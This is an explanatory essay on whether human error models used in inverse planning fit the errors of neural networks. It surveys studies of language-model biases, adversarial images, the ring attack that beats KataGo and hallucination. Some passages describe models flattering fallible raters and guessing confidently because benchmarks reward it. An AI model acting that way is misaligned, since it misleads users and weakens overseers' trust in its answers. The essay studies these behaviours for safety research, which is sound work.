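# Whether Models of Human Bounded Rationality Fit the Errors of Neural Networks

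## How goals are inferred from imperfect behaviour

Bounded rationality is the pursuit of goals with limited information, time or computing power, which leads to errors. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist, proposed the idea in the 1950s to challenge economists' assumption that people know everything relevant to a choice and calculate without mistakes. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have since built mathematical models of how people fall short of that standard.

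Researchers also use these models for goal attribution, which means inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. They now want to do this for neural networks, programs that learn from data. Developers train language models, the networks that produce text, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer, and nobody writes down the objective a model learns. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) treats this as a safety problem and recommends inverse reinforcement learning as one way to investigate it. This method infers a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, from behaviour. But such methods use models of human error, and researchers disagree about whether those models fit neural networks.

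### Why an observer needs an error model

A single action can have several explanations. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to the place she was always going, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that the observer didn't know about and set off on the next.

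To learn something from the turn, an observer needs an error model, which is a view of how often, and in what way, people act against their own aims. An observer who assumed that people never err would have to reject the erratic-walker explanation, since a perfect planner does not double back on the way to a fixed destination. Without any assumption about errors, the observer could not reject any explanation, because any action is compatible with any goal if the agent is bad enough at pursuing it.

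Inverse planning makes the reasoning exact by means of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})$$

The observer starts with a prior probability for each candidate goal, multiplies it by the probability of the observed actions if the agent had that goal, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. To calculate the probability of the actions, the observer works out the best plan for each goal and then uses an error model to describe how the agent's actions scatter around that plan. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a step along the grid has a penalty of 1, a diagonal step has a penalty of the square root of 2, and no penalties apply after the agent reaches the goal, so the best plan is the shortest path.

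The usual statement about scatter is Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(a'))}$$

Here Q_g(a) is the value of action a to an agent with goal g, including what the agent can achieve afterwards, and the sum in the denominator is over all available actions. Beta is the rationality parameter. The agent chooses at random when beta is zero and almost always takes the best action when beta is large. Computer scientists call the formula a softmax.

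Suppose an agent reaches a junction and turns left. Before the turn, an observer thought the agent's goal was equally likely to be on the left or the right. Turning toward the goal is worth 1 more to the agent than turning away from it. With beta = 2, the agent turns toward its goal with probability 0.88 and away from it by mistake with probability 0.12, so the posterior probability that the goal is on the left is 0.88. With beta = 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and the posterior is only 0.62. The observer would have to see four such turns at beta = 0.5 to become as confident as after one turn at beta = 2.

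The meaning of beta depends on the units of value, because doubling every value and halving beta leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Noise is also only one kind of error. If the observer knew that this agent reliably mixes up left and right, the same turn with beta = 2 would give the left-hand goal a posterior of 0.12.

How much error is inferred from behaviour also depends on what is assumed about goals. Baker and colleagues compared several versions of inverse planning. If an agent is assumed to have one fixed goal, only a low beta can explain a detour. If its goal can change, or if it can have a subgoal, the same detour may involve hardly any error. In their first experiment, 16 people watched animated dots move through mazes and rated, at chosen moments, which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. Across 99 animations, the version with changeable goals matched the ratings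 best, with beta at 2.0 and a 0.25 probability that the goal changed after each step.

This is good evidence about observers, but it is no evidence about how movers err, because the experimenters drew the paths. Much of the psychological support for inverse planning likewise concerns how people interpret one another, and an interpretation that comes naturally to people can still be wrong.

### From Luce's choice rule to inverse reinforcement learning

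The Boltzmann formula came into the field from mathematical psychology. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that the relative odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option can be assigned a positive strength, and that the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all available options. Writing the strength as the exponential of beta times a value gives the softmax.

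A known weakness of the axiom is that adding a duplicate of an option distorts the probabilities. A driver who likes two roads equally should take each half the time, but if the modeller lists one of them twice, say as two lanes, the rule gives that road a probability of two thirds. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem for robots that predict human movement. The distortion matters a good deal when the options are whole paths of movement, because countless paths are near-copies of each other.

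Early inverse reinforcement learning assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, with no noise. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, looked for reward functions that would make the behaviour optimal. They found far too many, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. They therefore preferred rewards that favour the observed behaviour over the alternatives by the widest possible margin. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead computed a probability distribution over reward functions, using Boltzmann choice to link rewards to actions.

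Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions, so that a path's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. This changes the predictions. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Softmax choice at each junction gives the separate route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each, while softmax choice over paths gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both versions to GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles. The path version did slightly better on trips held back from the fitting. Its most likely route matched 79 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 77 per cent for the junction-by-junction version and 72 per cent for a rule that picked the fastest route. Because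 these data record people acting, they test an error model more directly than ratings of animated dots do. However, the score measures only route prediction, and nobody checked the recovered preferences against what the drivers wanted.

Baker and colleagues applied the same method in psychology, where it became known as Bayesian theory of mind. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) extends it to infer an agent's beliefs as well as its goal, but still uses the softmax (with a minus sign, because its Q measures cost). In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) list three common assumptions about behaviour: optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and a related model that rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied. They regard all three as misspecified for people, meaning that the assumed link between preferences and behaviour differs from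 the real one, and they prove which differences do harm.

### Error models built from human evidence

**Noisy choice.** People offered the same options twice may choose differently. L. L. Thurstone modelled this in 1927 for paired comparisons, in which a person judges, for example, which of two things is heavier or better. He supposed that the impression each thing makes varies from one occasion to the next. Economists call the general form a random utility model. If the variation follows a Gumbel distribution, picking whichever option seems best at the moment produces exactly the softmax, and a higher beta means less variation. Time pressure makes people's choices less accurate, which a modeller can express as a lower beta.

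A heuristic is a rule of thumb that uses only part of the available information. Simon's example was satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. The best-known evidence comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiments in the 1970s. In one, they spun a wheel of fortune and then asked participants what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among people who saw it stop at 65. Errors like these are systematic, so averaging more answers does not remove them.

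In models of **limited attention**, a person chooses sensibly given what he notices, but he misses something relevant. When Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft labelled goods in a grocery shop with prices that included sales tax, sales of those goods fell by about 8 per cent, although customers had already been paying the tax at the till. In the version that economists call rational inattention, people also decide what is worth noticing, so their errors should become rarer as the stakes rise.

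Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, a model of choice under risk, in 1979, based mostly on hypothetical gambles they gave to students and university staff. It accounts for a pattern that the French economist Maurice Allais had described earlier. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. When an 89 per cent chance of $1 million is removed from both options, many of the same people switch to the $5 million gamble. Someone who consistently weighted outcomes by their probabilities would not switch. Prospect theory explains the switch by assuming that people distort probabilities. It also assumes that they become less sensitive to changes as amounts grow, and that a loss weighs more with them than an equal gain, which is called loss aversion.

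**Limited depth of strategic reasoning.** In one guessing game, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If all players reason to the end, they all name 0. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, many guesses fell near 33, the best reply to an average of 50, or near 22, the best reply to 33. Level-k models describe players by the number of such steps they take. Game theorists also model noisy choice with quantal response, in which each player's softmax choices allow for the noise in the other players' choices. In this model, game theorists write beta as lambda.

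**Mistaken goals and plans.** The models described so far all treat the agent's goal as fixed, and most cover a single decision. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) covers sequences of actions, which can go wrong at three levels. The agent may temporarily pursue a garbled version of its goal. It may plan only a few steps ahead, with a search budget that varies each time it plans, and miss later consequences. Or it may plan well but execute the wrong action. Each kind of mistake has its own parameters, and the observer allows for all three when inferring the goal.

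Alanqary and colleagues tested this against human judgments in two small worlds. In one, an agent collects coloured gems from behind locked doors, and each key works only once. In one case the agent uses a key on the first door to the red gem without first collecting the other keys it needs, so it can never reach the gem. People recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as that door opened. The three-level model inferred the same goal, though it was run without goal mistakes because this world is too simple for them. An observer model based on Boltzmann rationality shifted toward the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. In the other world, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it built "paer", people thought it meant "pear", while the Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves from there.

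Over all 16 paths in each world, the fuller model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 and 0.86. But the Boltzmann model did slightly better in the gem world when the agent took only a few false steps, and in the block world it also handled short-sighted plans well. Alanqary and colleagues suspect that those planning mistakes, which took only one or two moves to undo, were too brief to distinguish from noise. A crude error model may therefore be good enough unless mistakes are long or irreversible. The samples were small (18 and 27 people after exclusions), and the experimenters designed the mistakes, so the results again concern how people interpret errors.

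**False beliefs.** An agent can also act sensibly on false beliefs. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who is looking for a mislaid phone and whose memory of where it was has decayed. The search looks foolish to anyone who knows where the phone is, but each step makes sense given what the searcher remembers. The paper's method uses only a person's actions to estimate how fast their memory decays, and in a simulated maze it recovered the true rate from fewer than 100 steps. The agents in that test were simulated from the same model, so the result shows that the inference can work when the error model is right, but not whether people forget in this way.

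### What "error structure" means

Two agents that fail equally often can still need quite different error models, because their errors can differ in structure. Error structure is the pattern of an agent's failures. It includes which items the agent fails on, how its failures depend on context, whether they recur in the same situation, and whether they stem from false beliefs, poor planning or slips of execution.

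An observer who models an agent as Boltzmann-rational makes several assumptions about its errors. Under this model, errors are common when the options are close in value and rare when they are far apart. Context affects choices only through the values. Mistakes repeat no more often than chance would produce, and they are all slips, since the agent knows the value of each action but sometimes fails to take the best one.

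At the junction, with beta = 2, an agent with the right-hand goal turns left by mistake 12 per cent of the time. Three such mistakes in a row should happen about once in 600 tries. But suppose the agent has a false belief about the junction and turns left every time. An observer who still uses the Boltzmann model will treat each left turn as further evidence for the wrong goal, so more data will make the observer more confident but no more accurate. After three turns, the observer will give the wrong goal a probability of 0.998.

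There are four main views on whether models of human bounded rationality describe the errors of neural networks. Some researchers think they do, at least for networks trained on human writing. Others think networks err in ways these models leave out, for example by failing at tasks that people find no harder than the ones the network does very well. A third view, between these two, is that networks are boundedly rational, but under their own limits rather than the human limits of memory, time and attention. The most sceptical view is that behaviour alone cannot establish which model of errors is right for any agent, because a different goal combined with a different pattern of errors can produce the same actions.

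## The case that human error models carry over to neural networks

The case for using human error models on neural networks is strongest for language models, because they learn from text that people wrote. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the network learns to predict the next word in a large body of writing. The writers misremembered things and jumped to conclusions, so a network that always predicted what a perfect reasoner would write next would often be wrong. Training therefore pushes the network to reproduce people's errors along with their knowledge. This argument does not apply to a network that learned chess by playing against itself.

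If biases come from pretraining, they should survive later training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this by training language models further on different sets of instructions and answers. The models mostly kept the cognitive biases they had started with. When the researchers grouped models by their patterns of bias, models with the same pretraining ended up together, and the instruction data made little difference. This traces the biases to pretraining, but not to any particular property of it. It is also a problem for the argument, because if human writing in general were enough to determine a model's biases, the pretraining groups should have been hard to tell apart.

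The people whose preferences guide the later training are fallible too. A rater who likes to be told he is right will reward flattery, and a rater in a hurry may reward an answer that only looks thorough. A model's faults should therefore reflect the weaknesses of its raters. But a network can learn to exploit a weakness without sharing it.

Another argument for this view applies however networks learn. Inverse planning only requires an error model to give the right probability for each action under each goal, whatever goes on inside the agent. The economist Milton Friedman defended economic theory similarly in 1953. He argued that expert billiard players make their shots as if they had worked out the geometry, so a theory that assumes they did will predict the shots well.

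Under this "as-if" defence, the only test of an error model is how well it predicts the network's behaviour. A good fit in one setting is not enough, because an observer compares several candidate goals, and the model must describe what the network would do under each of them, including goals the network doesn't have.

### The same everyday questions for people and models

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked directly for errors that people and language models share. They wrote 433 short problems about everyday situations, each with a blank and two possible answers. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader must choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The right answer is colder, because the soup is not on the stove. They gave 142 people 55 problems each and gave 46 language models the full set.

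People chose the right answer 71 per cent of the time. Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, fitted the human data best and was right 61 per cent of the time. The problems covered 11 kinds of situation, each with the blank replacing either the outcome or something earlier in the story, which made 22 groups. Across those groups, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the strength of Gemma's preference for the right answer.

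People and models both did well when the soup was on the stove but badly when a one-word change put it on the table. In a follow-up, Studdiford and Lupyan swapped words that should not have affected the answer. With coffee on the table, 79 per cent of people correctly expected it to get colder, but with stew on the table, fewer than 1 per cent did. Gemma was even more sensitive to such swaps, and its answers correlated with people's at 0.40.

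Inattention does not explain all of this. In a second group of participants, the researchers repeated questions that people had got wrong. Participants' accuracy on the first and second presentations correlated at 0.60, and an error the first time made an error the second time 3.84 times as likely. The evidence is moderate, and the paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another.

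A softmax chooser picks the better of two options at least half the time, however low its beta, so noise around the true values cannot produce the stew result, an accuracy below 1 per cent. If a human error model carries over here, it must include systematic errors that depend on content, which the Boltzmann model usually used in inverse planning does not. Some of these answers may not be errors, since a reader who learns that Ali has turned on the stove may reasonably assume that he wants to heat the stew.

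Studdiford and Lupyan also looked for a shared mechanism, which the as-if defence does not require. They examined language models' attention heads, components that carry information between words. Some heads responded mainly to the objects in a problem, and others to its structure. Switching off the object-sensitive heads reduced Gemma's match with people more than switching off the structure-sensitive heads or randomly chosen ones. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. The evidence for people is indirect, because nobody can run the same experiment on them.

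The strongest models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90 and 87 per cent, and they matched human answers less well because they avoided many human mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote longer reasoning on the problems that people tended to miss, so some of the same problems were difficult for it even when it did not make the same errors.

### One decision model for both

A human error model might also carry over in form but with different parameter values. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) tests this with a game of four buttons. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the other three show red half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one. Up to three buttons are blocked in any round. A red result favours the pressed button being the biased one by 1.8 to 1, while a green result counts against it by 5 to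 1. Forty-six people played 100 games each, and language models played over 55,000 games in a text version.

The paper describes every player, human or machine, with the same formula. In simplified notation, each button j has a running total of evidence, h, which determines the probability of choosing it:

$$h_{t,j} = (1-m)\,h_{t-1,j} + \Delta_{t,j}, \qquad P(j) \;\propto\; b_j\, o_j \exp(\kappa\, h_{t,j})$$

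Delta is the evidence from the latest press. The memory parameter m is zero for a player who weighs all the evidence equally. At m = 0.2, evidence from five rounds ago counts for a third of its original weight. A negative m gives early evidence too much weight. The strategy parameter kappa has the same function as beta. The term b is a bias toward certain buttons regardless of the evidence, and o reduces the probability of pressing a blocked button.

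People named the right button in about 61 per cent of games, roughly the same as GPT-5 mini, the best of the models. When models reasoned at greater length before answering, most of them weighed old and new evidence more evenly, followed the evidence more closely in their final choice and showed less bias, all of which brought them closer to people. But when they gathered evidence, their choice of which button to press next still depended less than people's on what they had already seen. Simulated players with the fitted parameters reproduced the main features of both human and machine play.

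Within this one game, that is good support for the as-if defence. But one of the four parameters describes an error that people could not make, because their screen did not let them press a blocked button, whereas models sometimes tried to press one. Longer reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they may have come to resemble people only because both were approaching the right answer. The best reasoning models matched people better than models that other researchers had trained on large collections of human choices, which is the reverse of what one would expect if human-like decisions came mainly from human data.

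### A human model of polite speech

The button game gave every player the same goal. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* comes closer to goal attribution, because it estimates how much weight a speaker puts on competing aims. It borrows a model that psychologists built in 2020 to explain why people who think a cake deserves one star tend to call it "not amazing". The speaker has a true opinion s, from one to five stars, and chooses one of eight phrases u:

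$$P(u \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\,w_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u,s) + w_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u) + w_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)\,]\big)$$

The first term rewards informing the listener, the second rewards making the listener feel good, and the third rewards appearing to strike a particular balance between the two. The weights w stand for the speaker's goals, and alpha is again the rationality parameter.

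The fitted parameters gave an average squared error of 0.03 on answers held back from the fitting, compared with 0.06 for parameters drawn at random. Random parameters are a weak baseline, so this result shows that fitting the human model helps, but not that the model predicts better than a rival would.

A more useful test was to tell the language models which goal to pursue. The fitted weight on informing was high when the prompt asked for informative answers and lower when it asked for answers that make someone feel good, so the method partly recovered a goal the researchers had set. People given similar instructions in the original study showed a similar pattern in that weight. But the language models reacted much more strongly than people did, and their other two weights did not follow the human pattern. The paper warns that the aims in the cognitive model, which psychologists chose to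 explain people, may not best describe a language model.

The same work provides some evidence about training on human judgements. The researchers trained two small models, one Llama and one Qwen, on each of two sets of rated answers. Models trained on human ratings from Anthropic, which favoured helpful and harmless answers, gave more weight to the listener's feelings than models trained on a synthetic set, which favoured truthfulness and following instructions. However, the two sets rewarded different qualities, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of human raters. The starting model seemed to matter more than the ratings, which agrees with what Itzhak and colleagues found about pretraining.

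### The car wash and salience bias

Heuristics are the obvious candidate for a human model of systematic errors. In a well-known example of such an error, a person wants to get his car washed at a car wash 50 metres away and asks a language model whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there too. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, attribute this to salience bias, in which a prominent detail such as a number leads a model to overlook an unstated requirement of the task.

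One test consists of 1,145 requests, each of which asks for help with a plan that cannot work and includes figures that could prompt a model to calculate. For instance, someone wants to carry water in a slotted spoon or light a lighter 50 metres under water. A model succeeded if it identified the problem and refused to plan around it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate of the 12 models tested, at 54.8 per cent, and eight models scored below 30 per cent. Models failed more often when requests contained more irrelevant figures.

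The failures were often not due to missing knowledge. In some, the model's output identified the problem but still helped with the plan. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, each model answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. This fits the heuristic reading well, since limited attention can also lead people to overlook things they know.

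Models also tended to fail on the same items. The overlap was greatest among the weaker open-weight models, while Claude Opus 4.7's failures overlapped least with those of the others. But Wu and colleagues measured raw overlap, which is high by chance when failure is common. If two models each failed on a random 85 per cent of the items, both would fail on 74 per cent of the items that at least one of them failed. At a failure rate of 50 per cent, the figure would be 33 per cent. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect how often models fail rather than which items they fail on.

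Wu and colleagues did not test people on any of these items. They also kept items partly because a strong model had failed on them, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a software company's write-up, reports that 71.5 per cent of 10,000 people chose to drive when asked the original question. More than a quarter therefore made the same mistake as the models, but answers to one question don't show which of the other items people would miss.

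For now, "salience bias" is a term from human psychology applied to an error in language models. It predicts that failures will increase with the number of distracting figures. A human error model would also have to use people's answers to predict which items a language model gets wrong and how often.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a regularity that could support predictions of this kind, although it comes from language models. The study compared seven models' preference for walking over driving to a car wash and to a coffee shop at various distances. Walking a short way to a coffee shop makes sense, but a car wash requires the car at any distance. Yet all seven models' preference for walking varied with distance in much the same way for both trips. The need for the car only shifted the curve toward driving by a roughly constant amount, and at 100 metres the shift was too small to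 change the answer in six of the seven models. An observer could use such a curve to predict answers at untested distances. Researchers would need to find the same curve in people before calling it a human heuristic.

### Hard sentences

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) compares 5,380 human answers with those of 31 language models on the same items. It covers seven constructions that people find hard and pairs each difficult sentence with an easier version. One difficult sentence is "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because many readers take the deer to be what the man was hunting and have to revise that reading when they reach "ran". When asked about the misreading in sentences of this type, such as whether the man hunted the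 deer, only 13 per cent of people answered correctly.

Most models, like people, did worse on the difficult version of a sentence than on the easier one. The exceptions were very weak models, which failed on both versions, and very strong models, which got both right. Models varied more in how well they agreed with people on which constructions are hardest. Among open-weight models, this agreement generally increased with size. The highest rank correlation with people was 0.93, for OpenAI's o4-mini. With seven constructions, that is equivalent to two pairs of adjacent constructions swapping places in the ranking, though it is also the best of 31 results.

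The disagreement about ranking came mostly from garden-path sentences, which were harder relative to the other constructions for models than for people. GPT-5, with little reasoning, got 47 per cent of garden-path questions right and 94 per cent of the others, while people got 26 per cent of garden-path questions right and 32 per cent of the others. Part of the gap between people and models may come from the procedure, because people saw one word at a time for 400 milliseconds and could not look back, whereas the models had the whole sentence.

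### Similar averages and different mistakes

Critics object that people and models can have the same average bias and still make different mistakes. Suppose people err in 5 per cent of choices of one kind and 55 per cent of choices of another, while a network has the two rates reversed. If both kinds are equally common, people and the network each err 30 per cent of the time. Now suppose an observer uses the human rates to infer which of two equally likely goals the network has, where each goal favours a different action. After seeing the network make one choice of the first kind, the observer will be 95 per cent sure of its goal but will be wrong 55 per cent of the time.

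The everyday-reasoning results give this objection some support. Gemma's correlation with people was 0.89 across groups of problems, but only 0.40 across the follow-up problems that differed in an irrelevant word. Someone who relied on the 0.89 correlation would expect to make far more accurate predictions about individual problems than they actually could.

Supporters can reply that people do not predict one another perfectly either. Studdiford and Lupyan compared how well Gemma's answers and the average human answers matched each participant's answers. Gemma did about as well as the human average in 15 of the 22 groups of problems. The human data for individual problems are also noisy. Each problem in the main set received an average of about 18 human answers, so chance alone would typically move its measured accuracy by about 11 percentage points. The reply is fair for Gemma, although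 with so few answers, the comparison could miss a real difference between Gemma and the human average.

They can also point out that an observer usually infers a goal from many actions, so an error model that is right on average may be good enough. This holds if the mistakes the model doesn't predict point toward different goals and cancel out, but not if they keep pointing toward the same wrong goal, as with the agent that turned left at every junction because of a false belief.

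Another reply is to keep the form of the human model and estimate new parameters for each network, as in the button game. But the researchers had set the goal in that game, so they could tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. An observer trying to discover a network's goal would have to estimate the parameters on other tasks, where the goal is known, and hope that they still hold.

The reply is harder to make for the most capable models. On both the everyday problems and the hard sentences, models resembled people less as they stopped making human mistakes. An error model matters less when there are fewer errors to explain, but Claude Opus 4.7 still failed on nearly half of the salience-bias items. Without human answers to those items, nobody can say whether its remaining errors are the kind people make.

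## The case that neural networks err in ways human models leave out

Critics of the human models argue that people and networks err for different reasons. Models of human bias describe the limits of a mind that has little working memory, gets tired and learned to see and choose in a particular environment. A network's errors depend on its training data, the score that training increased and the form of its input. Language models, for instance, receive text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters, so they can struggle to count the letters in a word. If the causes differ this much, people and networks may make similar errors on one set of tasks but different errors on the next.

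Jiang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime*, controlled one of these causes directly. They trained image networks to estimate the ratio of a shorter bar to a taller one in a bar chart. Some networks saw only small ratios during training. Their average error on new charts within that range was 0.008, but beyond it the error grew almost linearly. Across 80 training runs with different selections of ratios, the error had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance from the test ratios to the nearest training ratios.

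People's errors on the task were about four times as large as those of the best-trained networks and depended more on the chart's layout. The correlation between human and network errors was 0.01 in one comparison and -0.02 in another. The networks' errors were so small that there was little variation for human errors to match, and a network that reads only bar charts is far simpler than a language model. Still, the training data predicted these networks' errors very well, while human errors did not predict them at all. Observers of commercial models usually can't predict errors this way because they don't have the training data.

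Critics have evidence against three assumptions of the Boltzmann model: that very bad mistakes are very rare, that the agent knows the value of each option, and that context affects choices only by changing those values.

### Small changes and lost games

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network fail. In the best-known case, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence. After a change too faint to see, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence. They calculated the change as follows:

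$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y is the correct label and L measures how badly the network's output fits that label. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would worsen the fit. The attacker moves every value by the same tiny amount, epsilon, in the direction that makes the fit worse.

The effect is large because the tiny changes add up. Suppose a network's score for "gibbon" is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, with weights of size 0.01. Moving every value by 0.007 in the direction that raises the score adds 10.5 to it. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.03. A network can therefore be very robust to random noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes deliberately.

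Go is a better test of goal inference, because the player's goal is known. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, measured in visits. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that Tony Wang and colleagues trained solely to beat KataGo. This adversary loses to human amateurs, but it won 97 per cent of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move.

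The adversary wins by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around some of the adversary's stones. KataGo fails to protect the ring in time, and the adversary surrounds and captures it. A Go expert on Wang's team learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

Defences have had only partial success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three:

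- **Training on ring positions.** KataGo's developer has included these in its training since December 2022. Later versions defended well against the original adversary, but a new one won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from 64 visits, so it was searching about a thousand times as much as that.
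- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the last adversary still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. Its training had taken about a quarter as much computing as the defender's.
- **A different kind of network.** Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program built on a vision transformer, in place of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. Ring attacks beat it too.

More search makes the defended program harder to beat. According to the project's page on *Iterated adversarial training*, one new adversary won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits but 4 per cent at 4,096. Still, none of the defences stopped every newly trained adversary, and Tseng and colleagues kept that conclusion in the peer-reviewed version of April 2025.

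A Boltzmann observer would take such a defeat as evidence that KataGo was playing to lose. Let the value of a move be the probability of winning after it, and suppose that in ordinary games KataGo plays the best move 100 times as often as one that is 5 percentage points worse. Beta is then about 92, and a move that is 90 points worse should be about 10^36 times rarer than the best one. Even if the observer had put the chance that KataGo was playing to lose at one in a million, one such blunder would make him practically certain of it. He could avoid this conclusion by lowering beta, but he would then expect poor play in ordinary positions, where KataGo is superb.

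A better explanation is that KataGo misjudges the position. Tseng and colleagues suspect that it learned, from playing against copies of itself, a way of assessing groups that fails when they form rings. If so, KataGo chooses well given its own estimates, but those estimates are badly wrong in a class of positions that amateurs easily learn to handle. Noise around the true values, however large, does not describe this kind of error.

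Defenders of the human models can reply that adversarial images sway people too. In 2018, Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool several networks at once and showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. People's choices between two labels shifted toward the label the attack targeted. Later experiments found a slight influence even when people could look for as long as they liked.

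These effects are much weaker than a confident switch from panda to gibbon. However, the comparison favours people, because nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain and use it to design the worst image for a particular person. People may therefore be more fragile than the experiments show. This reply doesn't help much with Go, where people can see the trap and avoid it.

### Confident falsehoods

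A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. Adam Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025) that hallucinations arise from ordinary statistical error in pretraining and persist because later training and grading reward guessing.

Some facts follow no pattern that a network could learn. A network can learn spelling rules that apply to rare words, but it cannot infer a stranger's birthday from his name. Kalai and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This share matters because it is a good estimate of the probability of encountering a fact that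 is absent from the training data.

A model could still admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365 rather than zero, so developers who pursue high scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the model loses 3 points for a mistake, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

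OpenAI, where Kalai works, published figures that illustrate the problem. On a test of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that counted only correct answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

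The Boltzmann model does not fit errors that come from missing knowledge. It assumes that the right answer is the most common one, so a high enough beta would remove the mistakes. But a language model that never learned a person's birthday may give the same wrong date every time once its developers remove all randomness from its output.

However, not every hallucination reflects a settled belief. When Kalai and colleagues asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates. Those answers are better described as confidently stated guesses. Whether they count as errors depends on the model's goal. An observer who assumes the model is trying to tell the truth will see a mistake, but if its goal is a high score on an ordinary benchmark, guessing is the best available action.

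Kalai and colleagues point out that people also guess in exams that don't penalise wrong answers. People hold false beliefs too, so a model of human false belief might work for networks if someone replaced its account of where the beliefs come from. The model of a person looking for a mislaid phone, for example, explains false beliefs as the result of memory decaying over time. A language model's factual errors probably depend more on how often a fact appeared in the training data than on how long ago the model was trained on it.

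Some wrong answers are very stable. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested whether four commercial models could report which way each symbol pointed on charts of optotypes, the symbols that opticians use in eye tests. In its fast mode, Gemini was correct 43 per cent of the time, but its answers agreed 96 per cent of the time when the task was repeated. Errors were concentrated on one direction, which was right for Gemini and Grok and down for Claude. On a chart where every symbol pointed up, the fast modes of Claude and Gemini scored about zero.

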